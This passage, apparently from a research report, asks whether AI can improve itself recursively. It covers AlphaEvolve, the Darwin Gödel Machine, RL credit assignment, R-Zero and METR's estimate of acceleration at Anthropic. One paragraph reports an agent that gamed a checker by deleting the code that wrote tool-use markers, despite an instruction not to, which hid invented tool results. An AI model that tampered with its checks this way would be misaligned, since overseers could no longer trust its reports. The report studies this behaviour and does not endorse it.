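- Does the speed-up feed back into the next model? METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty, as Salvaggio reports. Some critics object that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, and others that its spending on computing power has grown even faster than its models' abilities, according to Hyperdimensional. Faster progress that a company has bought with more chips is not evidence of recursion.

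- Which inputs run short? Barnett names data and computing power. Lambert expects the limit to be the intuition of a few outstanding researchers, along with the time that experiments take. Yudkowsky guessed in 2017 that researchers who thought 1,000 times faster, using ordinary computers, might make progress 50 times as fast, whereas computers 1,000 times faster would give ordinary researchers a factor of 5 at most. If he was right, thinking is much the scarcer input, and AI systems can supply more of it.

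## Do evolutionary agents improve themselves or only their products?

Evolutionary agents mostly improve their products. An evolutionary agent generates many versions of a program, tests them and builds on the ones that score well. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has used this method to speed up the training of Gemini, the family of models that writes its code, but its search procedure remains almost entirely as people designed it. The Darwin Gödel Machine does rewrite the code that produces its next rewrite, and this made it better at rewriting. However, its language model never changed, and there is no clear evidence that its gains, or those of its successors, grow from round to round.

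### A language model as the source of mutations

Programmers have evolved software for decades by changing programs at random, testing the results and keeping the best. They had to write the rules for making changes by hand, and such rules often miss what matters in a particular problem. A language model can replace these rules because it has learned from a great deal of code and can propose edits based on an idea for improving the program.

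FunSearch, which Google DeepMind researchers published in *Nature* in January 2024, used a language model in this way to evolve single Python functions of up to 10–20 lines. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to whole files with hundreds of lines, in any programming language. It needs only thousands of suggestions from its models, while FunSearch needed millions. FunSearch used small models and gained nothing from larger ones, but AlphaEvolve works better with a stronger model. This matters for recursion because improvements to Gemini, the model AlphaEvolve uses, also improve AlphaEvolve.

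A person starts the process by supplying a complete program, which can be very crude, and marking the parts that may change. The person also writes the evaluator, which runs each candidate program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats a cycle:

1. **Store.** A database holds earlier programs with their scores.
2. **Selection.** AlphaEvolve draws one program from the database as the parent and a few others as inspiration. It favours high scores but keeps some variety, so that the search does not get stuck on versions of one idea.
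3. **Prompt.** It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, with instructions and any useful background, such as equations or research papers.
4. **Edit.** Gemini replies with the lines to replace and the new lines to put in their place. In 2025 a fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, supplied a large number of suggestions, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied occasional better ones.
5. **Scoring.** AlphaEvolve applies the edit and runs the evaluator. Cheap tests come first, and only programs that pass them go on to expensive ones.
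6. **Return.** Promising new programs go into the database, where they can become parents.

Useful edits accumulate over many cycles. In a search for faster ways to multiply matrices, 15 successive mutations changed how the program chose its starting values, how it measured error and how it corrected itself. When Novikov and colleagues gave Gemini the same initial program every time, the search did worse with the same amount of computing.

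People still choose what an evolutionary agent aims for, and that can take longer than the search itself. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would lead it to valid solutions.

### Why a 23% faster kernel saves only 1%

AlphaEvolve's best-known results have clear baselines:

| What AlphaEvolve improved | Baseline | Result |
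|---|---|---|
| A matrix-multiplication kernel for training Gemini | A rule designed by Google's experts | 23% faster on average |
| Gemini's overall training time | Training with the old rule | 1% shorter |
| Scheduling of jobs in Google's data centres | The rule already in use | 0.7% of all computing resources recovered on average |
| Multiplication of two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers | 49 multiplications | 48 multiplications |

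A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip, usually many times. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing the tile size in a kernel that cuts large matrices into tiles. It developed the rule on half of the matrix shapes collected from real use, and Novikov and colleagues tested the rule on the other half.

Training gains much less than the kernel does because the kernel accounts for only a small part of it. If one part of a job takes up a share p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the share of total time saved is

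p × (1 − 1/s).

If "23% faster" means s = 1.23, the part in brackets is about 0.187, so a total saving of 1% implies that the kernel took up about 5.3% of training time. In a 100-day run, the kernel's time would fall from 5.3 days to 4.3, and the run would last 99 days. Even if the kernel took no time, the run would still last almost 95 days.

Small savings could still add up. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) conservatively estimates that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, and attributes this largely to many incremental changes. It would take about 110 independent savings of 1% to make training three times as efficient. AlphaEvolve found its kernel rule after days of automated experiments, whereas engineers would have needed months, so it might find many more such savings. But it can find them only in parts of the process that an automatic evaluator can score.

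AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule assigns jobs so that fewer machines run out of memory while their processors are idle. A machine in that state can't take another job. AlphaEvolve used a simulator during the search, and measurements across Google's data centres later confirmed the gain.

The matrix result is more of a mathematical achievement than a practical one so far. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. Applying his method twice multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve's method needs 48 and works for complex numbers, the first improvement in this setting in 56 years. The faster Gemini kernel does not use this method, because AlphaEvolve changed only the kernel's tile sizes, not its arithmetic.

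AlphaEvolve also simplified a circuit in one of Google's upcoming AI chips by removing unnecessary bits. The company's design software independently found the same simplification at a later stage, so this example adds little to the case for AI-designed hardware.

These results form a loop. Gemini proposes edits, some of them speed up the training of later Gemini models, and a better Gemini should propose better edits. But Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say that the feedback takes months. A training run that is 1% shorter would by itself hardly make AlphaEvolve noticeably better.

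AlphaEvolve improves its own search procedure in one respect. The language model also suggests instructions for its own prompts, and AlphaEvolve evolves these in a separate database. Without this feature, the matrix search made less progress on the same budget. This goes slightly beyond improving products, but human researchers made the much larger improvement from FunSearch to AlphaEvolve.

The same is true of competing systems, such as ShinkaEvolve from the Tokyo company Sakana AI. People designed the new search procedure in each. *CodeEvolve* (2025) introduces another, an open-source system that beat ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve on 6 of 9 problems with matched settings and budgets. It also equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9.

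### An agent that edits its own code

An agent's harness is code too, so an evolutionary search can work on the agent itself. Zhang, Hu and colleagues at the University of British Columbia, Sakana AI and other institutions tried this in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). Their system tests whether a rewrite helps, rather than requiring a proof in advance as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does. They reasoned that improving a coding agent is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at improving itself.

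The search began with one simple agent. It consisted of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. The system then produced 80 new agents, each in the following way:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes this improvement into its own code, which creates a child.
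4. The child attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the best agents go on to a total of 200.
5. Every child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The probability of picking an agent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where α is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 40% and has no children gets about 0.27, so the system is almost three times as likely to pick the weaker agent. This keeps the search from committing too early to whatever is ahead. The ancestors of the best agent include two that scored worse than their own parents.

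On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50%. The system learned to replace specific text instead of overwriting whole files, and to make several attempts at a task and use a model to choose the best one. The final agent did about as well as the best human-designed open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organisers had reproduced, but worse than the leading proprietary agents.

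Zhang and colleagues also tested versions with parts of the system removed, on both SWE-bench and Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages. The first agent scored 14% on the Polyglot tasks they used for the comparison.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
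| No archive; the newest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In the second row, which is the most important for recursion, the agents still improve, but the agent that improves them stays the same. This version achieved 19 points of the 30-point headline gain on SWE-bench without recursion, so self-modification accounts for the other 11.

The remaining third is still evidence of recursion. An ideal test would give an old improver and a revised one the same systems to work on. This comparison comes close, but its two runs soon contain different agents. The revised agents were also better at producing working successors, since 51.3% of the children in the full system could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent made every edit.

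The full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while each run without self-modification or without the archive cost about $10,000. Zhang and colleagues compared the runs over equal numbers of rounds, so the full run had about twice the budget. The run without self-modification made most of its progress early, so doubling its budget might not have helped it much. But the better agents also cost more to run, partly because they made several attempts at each task, and some of their improvement came from this extra computation.

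Testing probably accounts for most of the cost. Testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. If 41 of the 80 new agents (51.3%) attempted that many, their tests cost more than $14,000. Replacing proof with testing makes it possible to build a Gödel machine, but checking each proposed change then costs money.

Zhang and colleagues also found reward hacking in a separate experiment, where they wanted the system to stop Claude from claiming to have used a tool when it hadn't. The agent's code wrote special markers into the record whenever a tool really ran. If Claude invented a tool result, it would imitate these markers in its own text, where a checker looked for them. One agent achieved a perfect score of 2 after just two modifications by removing the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. Claude could still invent results, but the checker could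 no longer detect them.

Another agent scored 1.67 by actually reducing the problem, so a search that kept only the top scorer would have kept the one that cheated. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checker's code from the agents; cheating was more common when they left it visible. They inspected the SWE-bench logs and code changes by hand and found no cheating, although o1 could see the official tests for the failed tasks and could in principle have passed on the answers.

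### The limit set by a fixed model

The Darwin Gödel Machine changed only its harness. The weights of its language model, the numbers that training adjusts, stayed the same, as did the o1 model that proposed improvements, the benchmark, the archive and the rule for picking parents. In the notation A(t) → U → A(t+1), where U is the update procedure, the agent's own code is part of both A and U, but much of U stayed as people had written it. Zhang and colleagues kept the search procedure fixed because evolving it as well might have taken far more computing power.

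Multiple attempts show why a better harness eventually stops helping. If a model solves a task with probability q on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)^k.

A task that the model solves 20% of the time has a 67% chance of at least one correct answer in five attempts. The harness can use this if it can identify the correct answer. More attempts don't help with a task that the model never solves. Other changes to the harness, such as better tools or a clearer prompt, can raise the success rate of each attempt, but only as far as the model can use them.

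The evolved harness remained useful when Zhang and colleagues changed the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks with the original harness and 59.5% with the evolved one. OpenAI's o3-mini improved from 23% to 33%. These gains make it unlikely that the system had merely adapted to the quirks of one model.

The results on Polyglot are less encouraging. The system evolved its Polyglot harness with o3-mini solving the tasks, and o3-mini's score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The evolved harness raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score only from 32.0% to 33.3%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%. Switching from o3-mini to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the original harness improved the score slightly more than all 80 rounds of evolution did with o3-mini.

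A new model can also make an old harness unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that recent models need simpler harnesses on today's coding benchmarks. They argue that harder work will still require outside memory, advanced tools and ways to run many agents in parallel, because better weights can't replace them. If they are right, harnesses will still matter, but each new model will make some of an agent's improvements to its harness obsolete.

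Both research groups see changing the model as the next step. Novikov and colleagues suggest training the next Gemini on what AlphaEvolve achieves, which would give the base model some of the ability that now comes from a long search. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting an agent rewrite the script that trains its own model. They did not try it, because training a large model is expensive and would have made the experiment much more complicated.

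### What changed in 2026

Some successors have made more of the improvement procedure open to change. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents can edit the procedure that modifies it, as the earlier Gödel Agent could, and both systems have improved performance in several domains. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, reviewed in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), chooses parents by the success of all their descendants instead of by their own scores. This addresses a weakness in the Darwin Gödel Machine, which assumes that an agent that is good at coding tasks is also good at producing better agents. However, people designed the new rule, so it improves the procedure but is not a self-improvement.

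A-Evolve-Training refined the weights of a 30-billion-parameter model over four rounds. *A-Evolve-Training* (2026) reports that the system worked with no human in the loop and finished within one point of the best human submission. The system also revised its own rules about what counted as evidence, in ways the people running the experiment would not have prescribed.

This is more autonomy than the Darwin Gödel Machine had, and it answers the objection that agents can improve only the code around a model. But the experiment used one base model, one benchmark and a search space that people had checked in advance. And although the result was close to the best human one, it does not show that the fourth round gained more than the first.

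The Chinese company MiniMax has brought these two kinds of work closer together. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes how the company's M2.7 model worked without human help through 100 rounds of analysing failures, changing a programming harness and testing the changes. M2.7 also handles 30–50% of the reinforcement-learning team's daily workload by reading logs, fixing faults and adjusting settings in training runs. People still plan the experiments and review the major decisions.

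*The Trinity* (2026) gives the clearest round-by-round figures. It describes an agent for tasks that involve images and other media as well as text. One component revises the agent's modules, another prepares new practice tasks, and a third collects experience from them. The underlying model stays fixed. Over four rounds, the average score rose from 39.1 to 73.2 on the 28 benchmarks the system practised on, and from 42.1 to 64.1 on 16 benchmarks it had not practised on.

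The first round produced most of this gain, and the improvements did not compound. The first round added 24.7 points on the practice benchmarks and 15.6 on the unfamiliar ones, while the next three together added 9.4 and 6.4. The 100-point ceiling does not fully explain the slowdown, because the first round closed 41% of the remaining distance to 100 on the practice benchmarks, and each later round closed only about 9–10% of what was left, on average.

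Gains can also be uneven when self-evolution changes the model's weights. *Self-Evolving Agents through Privileged Retrospective Distillation* (2026) tracked two small Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, over ten rounds of self-evolution. Both models improved a lot, with some setbacks, on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. On ScienceWorld, which involves simulated experiments, their scores fluctuated around the baseline before rising noticeably in later rounds. Their scores barely changed on SearchQA, a question-answering task.

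ScienceWorld is the best counterexample here to the idea that later rounds always gain less. However, a model's gains can rise late because it needs several rounds to learn a useful behaviour, even if it gets no better at generating improvements.

Chen and colleagues describe a related failure, "scientific amnesia", in which an agent's behaviour improves from one research project to the next but the agent accumulates no knowledge of how to do research. Such a loop can produce a long series of better products while starting each project with the same methods as the last. The Darwin Gödel Machine partly avoids this because child agents inherit its changes to the harness.

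Recursion in the narrow sense therefore already exists, because an agent can edit its harness in ways that make its later edits better. The Darwin Gödel Machine is good evidence for this, but the effect was smaller than the gain from ordinary search, the model stayed fixed, and the figures from *The Trinity* suggest that such gains shrink quickly. These gains are weak evidence for runaway self-improvement. In a stronger test, an agent would train a new model to run the next round, and researchers would check whether the new model achieved more than the old one with the same budget.

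## Can reinforcement learning on long tasks drive its own progress?

Reinforcement learning can drive its own progress for a while, because a model that becomes more reliable at short tasks starts to succeed at longer ones and can learn from them. It also avoids one limit on the Darwin Gödel Machine, since it changes the model's weights as well as its behaviour. But a longer task takes more computation to attempt and usually still gives only one pass-or-fail result. In R-Zero, an experiment in which language models set their own problems, most of the improvement came early and performance later fell.

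### How a model learns from one reward

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Developers train it by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, so that the tokens in good attempts become more likely. The hard part is working out which tokens made an attempt succeed. A correct solution of 10,000 tokens may contain two important ideas, a lot of routine algebra and a mistake that the model later corrected, but the checker gives the whole solution a single score.

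Value estimates help to divide the credit. The value function V gives the total reward that the model can expect from its current state, which for a language model is everything in its context so far:

V(s_t) = E[r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …]

Here r is the reward at each step, and γ is the discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight when it is below 1. If a task gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, with no discount, the value is the probability of success given the history so far. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) uses this probability to judge the steps of language agents.

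The advantage is the outcome minus the expected outcome. If a coding agent had a 30% chance of fixing a bug, the advantage is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 if it succeeds and 0 − 0.3 = −0.3 if it fails.

A critic, a network that learns to predict value, can also judge the steps in between. Say it puts the chance of success at 30% when the agent starts, 60% once the agent has found the bug, and 50% after a clumsy edit. The agent then repairs the edit and passes. The three steps changed the expected reward by +0.3, −0.1 and +0.5. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) combines such changes:

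δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

A_t = δ_t + (γλ)δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the later changes get. With λ = 0 and no discount, finding the bug has an advantage of 0.3, which depends entirely on the critic's estimates. With λ = 1 the advantage is 0.7, because the intermediate estimates cancel and leave the final reward minus the first estimate. With λ = 0.95 it is about 0.66. A low λ reduces the noise from later events in the task but makes training more sensitive to the critic's errors.

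Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a critic alongside the model and limits how far each update can move the model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no critic. It samples several attempts at the same problem and compares each reward with the group's average:

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25, each success gets an advantage of about 1.73, and each failure gets about −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so the clumsy edit gets as much credit as finding the bug. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

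GRPO is simpler and needs less memory. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) says that most open-source developers abandoned critics after the Chinese company DeepSeek used GRPO to train its reasoning model R1.

### Why long tasks teach slowly

PPO has traditionally used λ = 0.95. At that setting, a final reward keeps only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, of its weight 100 steps earlier. A chain of thought can run to thousands of tokens, so training its early tokens depends almost entirely on the critic's estimates.

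A discount factor, γ, similarly shortens the effective horizon to roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is about 100 for γ = 0.99 and about 10,000 for γ = 0.9999. A reward that far away keeps about 37% of its weight. Language-model developers mostly avoid this problem because nearly all of their training software sets γ to 1, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). The final reward then keeps its full value, but the training method still has to identify which steps earned it.

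Success is also rarer on long tasks. If a task has n parts and the model gets each one right independently with probability p, it completes the whole task with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.9, that's 35% for 10 parts and 0.5% for 50. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) shows that if only complete success earns a reward, the signal-to-noise ratio of the training updates shrinks in proportion to p^(n/2). Averaging over N attempts improves the ratio only by a factor of √N. At p = 0.9, keeping the same ratio when going from 10 parts to 50 therefore takes about 68 times as many attempts, and each attempt is longer.

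The training needed can grow more slowly than exponentially as tasks get longer. Wei and colleagues measured the noise in GRPO's updates on two simulated control tasks as they lengthened each from 5 steps to 200. The noise relative to the signal rose about 41-fold in one task and 28-fold in the other, roughly in line with the 40-fold increase in length. Both tasks gave a final reward based on average performance across all steps, so a partly successful attempt still received some reward. The exponential growth seems to come more from all-or-nothing rewards than from length itself.

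By the same formula, training that makes a model more reliable on each part also lets it learn from longer tasks. The success rate falls to 1% at about 44 parts when p = 0.9, and at about 90 parts when p = 0.95. Halving the error rate on each part therefore roughly doubles the length of task the model can learn from. Progress would keep accelerating only if each halving came sooner than the last, even though the new tasks take longer to attempt.

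### Repairing the critic

Training a 32-billion-parameter model on long reasoning with plain PPO shortened its answers and lowered its scores. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) traced this to two problems in the value estimates.

One cause was that developers usually initialise the critic by copying a reward model, which has learned to score finished answers and gives low scores to unfinished ones. The estimated value then rises as an answer progresses, whatever the model writes, so early tokens get undeserved credit and the model learns to write shorter answers. The other cause was the decay at λ = 0.95, which kept the final reward from reaching the critic's training targets for early tokens.

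The repaired version of PPO, VC-PPO, first trains the critic on answers from a fixed copy of the model. It then trains the critic with λ = 1, so that the target is the actual final reward, and trains the model with a lower λ, because noise does more damage there. On AIME, a US mathematics competition, VC-PPO scored 41.9% with a context of 8,000 tokens, compared with 5.6% for plain PPO and 35.8% for GRPO. With 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8% and GRPO scored 38.9%.

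A month later, another ByteDance paper, Yu Yue, Yufeng Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, made λ depend on the length l of the answer:

λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

They set α = 0.05, which gives λ = 0.98 for a 1,000-token answer and λ = 0.998 for a 10,000-token answer. They also removed parts of the method one at a time to see how much each contributed.

| Version | AIME 2024 score (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5 |
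| DAPO, an improved GRPO without a critic | 50 |
| VAPO without pretraining the critic | 11 |
| VAPO with the same λ for critic and model | 33 |
| VAPO without adjusting λ to length | 45 |
| Full VAPO | 60 |

The table shows that a badly trained critic is much worse than none, but it is less clear how much a good one helps. The critic may explain only part of VAPO's 10-point lead over DAPO, because VAPO also trains the model to imitate its own correct answers, which accounted for about 6 points.

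The critic matters for recursive self-improvement because it is part of the update procedure and learns during training. As its predictions improve, the updates it guides should improve too. This feedback is limited, though, because no critic can predict reward better than the true expected value. Human researchers also made the fixes that got the feedback to work.

### Agents that work for an hour

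Agents spend much of their time running commands and waiting for results. GRPO compares a group of attempts at the same task, so training on the group has to wait for the slowest attempt. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a method that trains on each attempt as soon as it ends and uses a critic to estimate the expected reward.

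Their method, SAO, updates the critic twice for every update of the model. It freezes the critic's attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, because these made training unstable. It also skips text from tools when it calculates advantages, since the model didn't write it. SAO uses VAPO's formula for λ but sets α to 1.5. At that setting, the final reward keeps about half its weight even at the first token of a long attempt, whereas with α = 0.05 it keeps almost none there. SAO therefore relies much more on the final reward and less on the critic's intermediate estimates.

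SAO raised a small Qwen model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, from 23.0% to 29.8%. An improved GRPO reached 27.0%, and VAPO's original recipe collapsed in Hou and colleagues' ablation tests. Hou and colleagues report that SAO was also used at a larger scale, in training GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

*FOCUS* (2026) describes a way to improve the critic during a long search task. The method restarts the agent from points partway through an attempt and uses the results to correct the critic's value estimates at those points. It chooses the points where restarting should reduce the critic's error most. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of deep search, the method scored 55.4%, 7.2 points above the best alternative.

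A critic is more likely to be worth the extra computation when a developer can run fewer attempts per update. Wei and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters to use a computer's command line. With 128 or 512 attempts per update, the versions with a critic led GRPO by up to 5.9 points. With 2,048 attempts, all the methods were within 0.6 points of one another. One version with a critic matched GRPO's performance at 512 attempts per update while using 128, and took 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At the largest batch size, however, GRPO matched the critics with 18–29% less computation. They ran each agent experiment only once, but critics' advantage also grew with task length in their simulated control tasks.

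Attempting the tasks takes most of the training time. In one SWE-bench experiment in *PEARL* (2026), it took 81.8% of the running time, even with four times as many chips as updating the weights. The tasks are also still fairly short. The coding experiments in *Li²SAO* (2026) stop each attempt after 300 turns or one hour, so they are weak evidence about agents that work for a whole day.

Waiting could itself become a limit. Suppose training needs 200 updates, as in the command-line experiments, and each update needs fresh attempts by the latest model. If each attempt takes an hour, training takes a little over eight days, but if each takes a week, training takes almost four years. Extra chips for parallel attempts don't shorten the wait. Developers can overlap the attempts, as SAO does, but the model then learns from attempts by older versions of itself. They can also make the agents faster,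 since a task that takes a person a week doesn't have to take an agent that long.

### Models that set their own problems

AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, is the model case of training that drives its own progress. Its network suggested moves and estimated the value of each position. A search used both to look several moves ahead, and usually found better moves than the network's first suggestions. Training taught the network to imitate the search and to predict who would win, which made the next search stronger. Because AlphaZero played itself, its opponent improved at the same rate and the games stayed challenging. As with AlphaGo Zero, though, the rules of the game always determined who had won.

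*Absolute Zero* (2025) applies the idea to a language model, which writes coding tasks and then tries to solve them. It uses code partly because a computer can verify the answers. *Dr. Zero* (2026) does something similar for agents that answer questions by searching, which supplies information from outside the model. As the solver improves, easy questions earn the question-writer less reward, so it writes questions that take more steps to answer.

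R-Zero has no outside check. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of one model. The Challenger writes mathematics problems and the Solver answers each one ten times. The Solver's most common answer counts as correct. If a share p of its answers agree with that one, the Challenger's reward is

1 − 2|p − ½|

minus a penalty for repetitive problems. The reward is highest when half the answers agree, so the Challenger learns to write problems that the Solver finds hard but not hopeless. The Solver then trains on the problems for which between three and seven of its ten answers agreed.

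Averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks, the scores (%) rose as follows:

| Model | Before training | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.6 | 46.4 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.6 | 52.7 | 53.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 27.2 | 29.3 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 36.6 | 38.5 |

R-Zero practised mathematics and Absolute Zero practised coding, so comparing them on mathematics favours R-Zero. Absolute Zero did better than R-Zero on general reasoning with the smaller OctoThinker model.

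The gains shrank quickly. For Qwen3-4B, training on problems from an untrained Challenger added about 2.4 points, and the first round with a trained Challenger added 3.7 more. The next two rounds together added between 0.4 and 1.2, depending on which of two totals reported by Huang and colleagues is correct. With further rounds, models of every size they tested got worse. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round, and the 4-billion-parameter model peaked after three. Larger models might improve for more rounds before peaking, but that would not mean their progress keeps accelerating.

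Majority voting is one likely cause of the decline. When the Solver's most common answer is wrong, training makes it more confident in the mistake, and this should happen more often as the problems get harder. The problems can also become too similar. Removing the penalty for repetition lowered Qwen3-4B's average by 3.3 points. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) proposes a different reward for the problem-writer to address this loss of variety. In the wider literature, Chen and colleagues likewise found that self-training works where answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and degrades elsewhere.

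### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Self-training would stop improving a model sooner if it only made the model more reliable at what it could already do occasionally. Yang Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning has this limit. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had many attempts.

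A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training could raise its single-attempt success to 50% without teaching it a solution it couldn't already produce. Training could also make the model stop using rare approaches that work on other problems, which would explain why the original models overtook the trained ones.

One reply is that a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, so giving the original model many attempts at a mathematics problem may overstate its ability. Another comes from *ProRL* (2025), in which Nvidia researchers trained a model for longer and on more varied tasks. The trained model could solve some problems that the original had failed at every attempt.

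The newer work by Fu and colleagues helps explain why experiments disagree. They gave a model partial credit on mathematics problems it almost never solved, rewarding it for reaching intermediate results from a reference solution. The model made no progress when trained on final answers alone. With partial credit, its success rate and pass@k both improved when it had more tokens to work with. Failure under one kind of reward therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning can't extend a model's abilities. But the reference solutions came from outside the model, so it didn't extend its abilities alone.

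The distinction also matters less for long tasks. A model that gets each part right 90% of the time would need more than a billion attempts, on average, to complete a task with 200 independent parts. At 99% per part, it would succeed about once in seven or eight attempts. In practice, the model can now do something it couldn't do before, even if training only made an existing ability more reliable. This argument doesn't apply if the task needs an idea that the model never produces, and the experiments on mathematics and code don't show how often research depends on such ideas.

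### Less learning per unit of computation

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that reinforcement learning is an inefficient use of computing power and becomes more so as tasks lengthen. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, it gets at most one bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question, for a whole attempt. If the chance of success is q, the average information per attempt is

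−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

This is 1 bit when q is 50% and only 0.08 bits when q is 1%. An attempt can therefore supply at most one bit, whether it takes 1,000 tokens or a million. If computation grows in proportion to tokens, making a task 1,000 times as long cuts the maximum information per unit of computation to a thousandth.

The calculation is right for a single final reward, but some bits are more useful than others. An agent may learn more from whether a long research plan worked than from millions of correct guesses about the next word. Developers can also get more bits from each attempt by checking its stages separately. A task with 50 stages can then supply up to 50 bits, if someone can write the checks. A critic helps by applying what it learned from earlier attempts, but Wei and colleagues measured a saving of less than fourfold, and tasks could become thousands of times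 longer.

So far, developers have made up for this inefficiency by spending more. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, suggests that the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning explains much of the faster progress since 2024. When reinforcement learning uses 1% of training compute, expanding it tenfold raises the total by only 9%. Once it uses half, the same expansion multiplies the total by 5.5. The post therefore predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. METR's November estimate of faster improvement at Anthropic suggests that the slowdown hadn't reached that company by then, but the estimate doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of better research.

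Better methods could offset the rising cost for longer. VC-PPO and VAPO greatly improved PPO's results by correcting faults in how it estimated value. Finding and correcting those faults took diagnosis, a few hypotheses and a series of experiments, and coding agents such as MiniMax's M2.7 can already do parts of that work. If reinforcement learning made models better at finding such faults, it would improve its own methods as well as the models. None of these experiments tested whether it does make them better at this.

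## How much is AI speeding up AI research now?

The best estimate so far, from METR, is that Anthropic improves its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, and that AI accounts for most of the difference. METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data, but would not be surprised if the true speedup were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from the public version of METR's analysis. At OpenAI, the length of the research tasks that models can finish without help has grown much more slowly than forecasters predicted.

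### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's staff worked on *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published it on 5 November. Anthropic showed them benchmark scores for unreleased models, training-compute figures, and records of how efficient its pretraining and reinforcement learning had become. They also saw headcounts, counts of code, spending on AI agents, internal surveys, and forecasts for a future model, and interviewed about 15 employees. The blogger thezvi reproduces METR's list of this evidence in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

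METR's work was limited to records and interviews, and it did not ask to try the unreleased models, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic also refused a few requests for data. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its work, though they give it access to their models, according to an Associated Press story carried by KSL.

METR's main measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They now rise about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

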